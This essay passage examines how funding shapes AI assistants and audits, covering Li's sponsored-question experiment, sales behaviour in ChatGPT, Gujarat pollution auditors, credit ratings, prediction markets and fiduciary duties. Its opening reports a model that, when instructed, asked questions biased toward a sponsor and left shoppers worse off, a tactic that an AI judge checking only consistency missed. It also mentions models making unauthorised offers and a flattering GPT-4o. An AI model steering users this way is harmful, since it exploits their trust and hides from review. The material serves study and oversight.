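An assistant can also favour a sponsor before it recommends anything. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones, each scored out of 10 on three qualities.

| | Comfort | Battery life | A third quality | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 4 | 6 | 9 | $103 |
| Pair B | 10 | 6 | 4 | $114 |

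Suppose the maker of pair B is the sponsor, and the assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" One shopper cares mostly about the third quality, a little about comfort and hardly at all about battery life. She truthfully answers "comfort", and the assistant recommends pair B. On Li's scale, pair B is worth 0.525 to her, while pair A would have been worth 0.760. Another shopper who cares most about comfort would give the same answer and get the right headphones, so nobody reading the two conversations could tell which shopper had received bad advice.

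Li tested this with simulated shoppers in order to know what each one wanted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked one question, and then a separate recommender that wasn't told who the sponsor was chose a product. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). When GPT-6 Sol was instructed to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's, the rate rose to 70%. Twelve shoppers ended up worse off than with a neutral question, and none ended up better off.

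In a milder version, Li told the model only that the platform benefited from one product and that the model should remain helpful. The recommender then chose the sponsored product exactly as often as it did with neutral questions. The model asked about both products' strengths in 39 of the 40 cases. So telling this model about the platform's interest wasn't enough to make it ask biased questions.

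That result differs from the flight experiments, where a mild hint was enough. Li's model was newer. The tasks also differed, and it may be easier to favour a sponsor when choosing between two flights than when thinking of a question. Forty simulated cases built from one simple template don't establish which difference explains the results or how real shoppers would respond.

The experiment does reveal a weakness in the common practice of checking advice against what the user said. An AI judge examined 20 of the conversations with biased questions and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's statements. It detected the problem only when it assessed whether the questions had covered the important differences. A recommender that has no information about sponsors can still serve them if something else controls what information it gets about the user. So keeping advertising software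 away from the system that writes the answers protects users only if that system also chooses the questions.

In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, ads appear beside the answer. But in September 2026 OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business pays for and that people can talk to after clicking its ad. The business then also has an interest in what the agent asks and how it words its answers. People will know they have clicked on an ad, but in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, most people who were told that the chatbot would promote certain books still chose one of them.

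### Looking for influence in ordinary answers

All of these experiments gave models sponsors or told them to sell. Without such instructions, ChatGPT seems to be bad at selling. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, found 56 old conversations with OpenAI's models in which people clearly wanted to buy something. In their first replies, the models used a phrase such as "I recommend" 24 times and a qualification such as "it depends" 32 times. They never used a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo".

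Tannenbaum also examined more recent replies from GPT-5.4 to 383 questions about purchases. The model never used such a phrase when people asked for a recommendation, but it did about 10% of the time when the question contained a word such as "buy" or "book". In a small trial with five imaginary products, instructing a model to act as a sales representative made it suggest a next step every time, up from two times in five. It was no better at choosing the right product, and it sometimes made offers it had no authority to make.

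Tannenbaum works for a company with a commercial interest in this result, and the paper also discusses the success of a specialised sales agent called Javo. It measures only the words in the replies, so it could miss an assistant that steers someone towards an expensive laptop without writing "add to cart". The older conversations ended in July 2025, before ChatGPT had ads. But the findings fit those of Salvi and colleagues. These models can sell very effectively when a company tells them to, and they seem to do little selling otherwise. Much therefore depends on the instructions and training a company chooses, which outsiders usually can't see.

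OpenAI's published evidence about its ads is indirect. In March 2026 it reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. This suggests that users don't find the ads very annoying, but it can't establish that the answers are independent, because people who don't notice any influence have no reason to lose trust. The advertising measurement companies DoubleVerify and IAS are also working with OpenAI on pilot checks, but these assess whether conversations are suitable for a brand to appear beside. Their purpose is to protect advertisers from embarrassing placements, so they don't protect users from biased advice.

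A direct audit would have to compare ChatGPT's answers with the ones it would have given without advertising. Qiu and Mei express the difference as

influence = P(product recommended, with the commercial intervention) − P(product recommended, without it),

for the same user and the same conversation. An outsider could approximate this by putting the same questions to ChatGPT through accounts with and without ads, then counting how often the answers named an advertiser. If 20% of answers normally did so, 1,000 answers from each kind of account would be enough to detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points. A smaller bias could go unnoticed, although it might be worth a lot of money across a billion users.

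Comparing the answers given to free and paying users could also mislead. The two groups may get different models, so a difference between their answers wouldn't have to come from advertising. If they get the same model, any bias that OpenAI had trained into it would appear in both sets of answers, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. An auditor could instead test whether ChatGPT recommends a company more often after the company starts advertising, relative to similar companies that don't advertise. That test would still miss a general change, such as the model becoming slightly more likely to suggest buying something. To find such a change, an auditor would need to see what OpenAI rewards in training and how it decides which version to release.

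## Changing who pays, or what is paid for

An outside auditor could examine what OpenAI rewards in training, but if OpenAI chose and paid her, she would have a reason to be lenient. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. An experiment there is the cleanest test of what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

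In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires an audit firm, which should visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes, and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some readings.

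The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
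- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below it. But the engineers found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

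Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. This shows that the firms had not become more honest in general, and it helps rule out the explanation that honest firms simply replaced dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but threatened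 closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing the payer, because all four parts were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and some parts would probably not work alone. Plants that could still choose their auditors would look for lenient ones even if a central fund paid the fee. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the fee.

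Two weaker comparisons suggest the other parts mattered. When accuracy began to affect pay, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for existing trends. Among auditors still paid by the plants, those whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate. The researchers didn't randomise either change, but the second suggests checks can improve honesty even when the payer stays the same.

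### Who should pay for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's and S&P, two of the largest, used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

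When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by an average of a fifth of a rating category, and the difference between the agencies disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A higher rating lowers a company's borrowing costs, and the average increase was worth about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. This comparison comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of who pays, although S&P chose to switch and may have changed in other ways.

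Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. It attributes this to companies sharing more confidential information with agencies they have hired. On this reading, S&P had been too harsh before the switch. But anyone who holds this view has to explain why S&P became more generous only where it had the most to gain.

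Some investors benefit when a risky, high-paying bond gets a good rating, because regulations make them hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher returns. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three agencies that charge issuers. They found that S&P's ratings were more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were equally accurate or less accurate.

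If investors pay instead of issuers, the payer therefore still has an interest in the result. The researchers who raised the money for the fund in Gujarat, by contrast, gained nothing from a low reading.

Penalties for past conduct haven't solved the problem either. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) found that rating agencies were slower to downgrade a company when a downgrade would raise its borrowing costs, especially if the company was one of their most profitable clients. Recent legal settlements between the main agencies and the American government did not prevent this.

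### Sponsoring a forecast

Someone who wants a forecast can also pay for it directly. Buterin hoped that hedgers would replace gamblers as the people who lose money on prediction markets, but a sponsor who wants the forecast can take the losses instead. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) proposed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and whose losses the sponsor covers.

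The sponsor sets an opening probability for each outcome, and anyone can then change it. A trader who moves the probability of an outcome from r to s receives

b × ln(s/r)

if that outcome happens. The result is negative if she lowered the probability, in which case she pays. The sponsor chooses b, an amount of money that determines the size of the rewards. The formula is the difference between two logarithmic scores, so she expects to earn most by moving the probability to what she believes.

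Suppose b is $1,000 and a yes-or-no question opens at 50%. One trader raises the probability of yes to 70%, and another then raises it to 80%. If the answer is yes, the first receives 1,000 × ln(0.7/0.5), or $336, and the second receives 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.7), or $134. The sponsor pays $470 altogether. If the answer is no, the two traders lose $511 and $405, and the sponsor gains $916.

The total of $470 is also 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.5), because the 70% in the middle cancels out. The sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade in between. It is largest when traders end up certain of the correct answer. If there are n outcomes and each starts with a probability of 1/n, the most the sponsor can lose is

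b × ln(1 ÷ 1/n) = b × ln(n).

With b = $1,000, that is about $693 for two outcomes and $2,303 for ten. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, notes that informed traders can expect a profit without finding anyone willing to bet against them. So the method works even if only one person knows anything about the question, whereas an ordinary market might attract no trades.

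A subsidy of this size won't buy much research, though. The analyst who spent $1,000 to learn that an event priced at 60% was really 70% likely would earn only about $22 on average by correcting the price. To cover her costs, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $46,000, and could then lose up to $32,000 on a question that opened at even odds. If the price closed at 70% and that was the true chance, the sponsor's average loss would be about $3,800.

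Subsidised markets also need traders. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor used a simple market maker of this kind to subsidise contracts on the possible effects of the 2008 American presidential election. The blogger doubted that the contracts had yet attracted enough trading to produce valuable information, but expected them to do so within weeks.

Even a good forecast may find few users, as happened at Metaculus, which doesn't depend on bettors. Hanson had hoped that forecasts could guide decisions directly, for example by estimating the chance of war under each presidential candidate. Metaculus has asked similar questions about what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. Schwarz, its former technology chief, wrote in Asterisk that potential users had not used those forecasts either. He thinks decision-makers also want explanations and a chance to ask further questions,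 and that political obstacles often prevent them from acting on a forecast they believe.

It is hard to know how many people use a free website's forecasts, since an official can read one without telling anybody. Schwarz cancelled a trip in February 2020 after learning about COVID-19 from Metaculus. This problem is much smaller when a sponsor needs an answer for a particular decision, because at least one user is waiting for the result.

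### Subscriptions instead of advertising

People who use an AI assistant can pay for it themselves, which removes the need for advertisers. In February 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI announced its advertising plans, Anthropic promised that its assistant, Claude, would remain free of ads. The announcement, *Claude is a space to think*, ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users hadn't asked for. Anthropic said it would rely on subscriptions and contracts with businesses.

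One of Anthropic's examples was a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can look for the cause, such as stress or a noisy bedroom, but one with ads also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to increase the time people spend with its assistant, although the most useful conversation might be short. It added that developers don't yet fully understand how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so advertising could have unpredictable results. Like Hitzig, Anthropic expected advertising to expand once a company's revenue targets depended on it.

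Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it had a commercial reason to draw this contrast. It also left itself room to change course, and said it would be open about its reasons if it did. Claude's users therefore have to trust Anthropic's promise about ads, as ChatGPT's users have to trust OpenAI's promise about answers.

The usual reply is that subscriptions also reward a company for keeping customers. Someone who keeps ChatGPT Go for a year pays six times as much as someone who cancels after two months. A company that depends on renewals has a reason to make its assistant pleasant, and perhaps to make people feel they can't do without it. OpenAI had no advertisers when it brought back GPT-4o for paying subscribers in August 2025.

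An extra hour of conversation gives an ad-funded company more chances to show ads, but a company that charges a flat fee earns nothing from it and pays for the computing. The flat-fee company would do best with subscribers who renew every month and seldom use the product. Subscriptions therefore give a company less reason to prolong conversations and no direct reason to favour one brand of laptop, but they still reward it for being liked.

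Subscriptions also leave out people who can't pay. Anthropic acknowledged that its choice not to run ads had drawbacks, and pointed to its free version, its discounts for nonprofit organisations, and the possibility of cheaper subscriptions. But its paying customers have to cover the cost of free users, while advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want more free users. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that most consumers would accept ads in return for free access but are wary of ads that are hard to tell from information.

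Anthropic's case rests on reasoning about incentives. Comparing Claude's answers with ChatGPT's wouldn't settle it, because the two differ in many ways besides their funding.

### A duty to the user

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (August 2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that the developer of an assistant that people use over long periods is a fiduciary. A fiduciary must act in another person's interests because that person relies on their judgement, as a trustee does when managing a child's inheritance. This standard would apply whether the money comes from ads or subscriptions.

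Lange argues that developers owe a fiduciary duty to the users of their assistants. Developers control how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users can't inspect the assistant's training or check whose interests it serves, and they become more dependent as they share information and build habits around it. Lange thinks the duty arises because developers design assistants to seem attentive and concerned for the user, which amounts to an undertaking to act for her even if the terms of service deny it. Control and dependence alone wouldn't create the duty, since employers also have power over their staff without owing them one.

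If so, the developer owes users loyalty, and an interest in keeping them engaged conflicts with that duty whenever engagement doesn't serve their welfare. The developer can breach the duty without harming anyone. A trustee who invests a child's money in her own business does wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the child was entitled to a decision uninfluenced by the trustee's own interests.

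For the same reason, correcting a model's answers doesn't remove the conflict. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, users got better answers. But the company still wanted people to come back, and it still chose which version they would get next.

Lange sees no conflict when a developer uses feedback that tracks whether users benefited. User satisfaction is an imperfect measure of benefit, so relying on it is at first a question of competence. Relying on it becomes disloyal if the developer knows the measure is misleading and doesn't correct it because that would reduce engagement. The clearest conflict comes from measures tied to retention or revenue, which would include subscription renewals.

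One objection is that every seller wants customers to return, yet a baker isn't expected to owe her customers a trustee's loyalty. Lange replies that a baker sells a finished product, while an assistant's developer provides continuing support and can alter the assistant after people have come to rely on it. Customers can also judge bread by tasting it, but users often can't tell whether an assistant's advice was good.

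This answer works well for an assistant that offers companionship or personal advice. It is weaker for one that people use to tidy spreadsheets, though Lange would include a general assistant if someone used it for months and trusted it with personal information. A friendly tone also seems weak evidence of a promise. The companies' own statements are better evidence, and few bakers make similar ones. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it wants Claude "to act unambiguously in our users' interests".

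The objection also has some force because doctors and lawyers, who owe such duties, profit when clients return. Lange accepts that developers may run profitable businesses. The difference, on this account, is that a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, while a developer may train its model to increase engagement. That is a good argument against using return visits to train models or choose between them, but it is much less persuasive against a developer that merely hopes its customers will renew.

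Lange would have developers eliminate a conflict if they can, and otherwise keep it from influencing their decisions. If they can do neither, they should stop the activity. To limit the influence, a developer would separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the model behaves, and would record the reasons for each decision.

Independent reviewers would also judge whether its training and testing serve users' interests. Lange describes a related review in the most detail, which would assess whether a developer monitors users' conversations well enough to notice harm that builds up slowly. Those reviewers would have no commercial tie to the developer, would see its training data and its estimates of monitoring costs, and could publish their findings.

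Lange leaves open who would pay the reviewers, but the Gujarat experiment suggests one arrangement. A regulator could assign reviewers at random, pay them from a charge on all developers, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the particles in a chimney, but the second team would have a harder job because it would need an agreed way to judge whether an answer had served the user.

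### Comparing the remedies

Some of these remedies change the payer, some change the measure, and others set rules for conduct while leaving both in place.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned, centrally paid and checked auditors | Payer, measure and oversight | A randomised experiment found far fewer false reports and less pollution |
| Credit ratings that investors pay for | Payer | Historical comparisons disagree about accuracy |
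| Subsidised market makers | Payer | Mathematics limits the sponsor's loss, but doesn't guarantee traders or users |
| Subscriptions for AI assistants | Payer | Mostly arguments about incentives |
| Ranking posts by stated preference | Measure | Less hostile posts, but fewer from the other political side |
| Penalties for wrong answers | Measure | Guessing no longer pays when confidence is low; few benchmarks use them |
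| Labels on sponsored recommendations | Conduct | No statistically significant effect on choices in a randomised experiment |
| Fiduciary duties for developers | Conduct | Legal and ethical argument, with no trial of the proposed reviews |

The remedy that changed the most things at once has the strongest evidence. Before the experiment, Gujarat had conduct rules that let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. False reports were common anyway, partly because nobody routinely repeated the readings. Lange's duties could fail in the same way if reviewers can't find out what a developer rewards.

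Changing the measure is usually easier to test than changing who pays, especially with AI models, but it can also be easier to undo. A company that still earns more from engagement has a reason to give a new measure less weight when it starts to cost money. Facebook's managers, for example, hesitated to extend a safety change that might reduce the interactions they were counting.

A new payer can remove the incentive to depart from the stated purpose, but only if that payer doesn't care which answer comes back. Such payers are rare, because people seldom pay for an answer unless they have something at stake. A hospital that sponsors a forecast of flu cases wants an accurate number, but a minister who sponsors a forecast of whether her own policy will succeed may prefer a flattering one, so someone else would need to write the question and decide the result.
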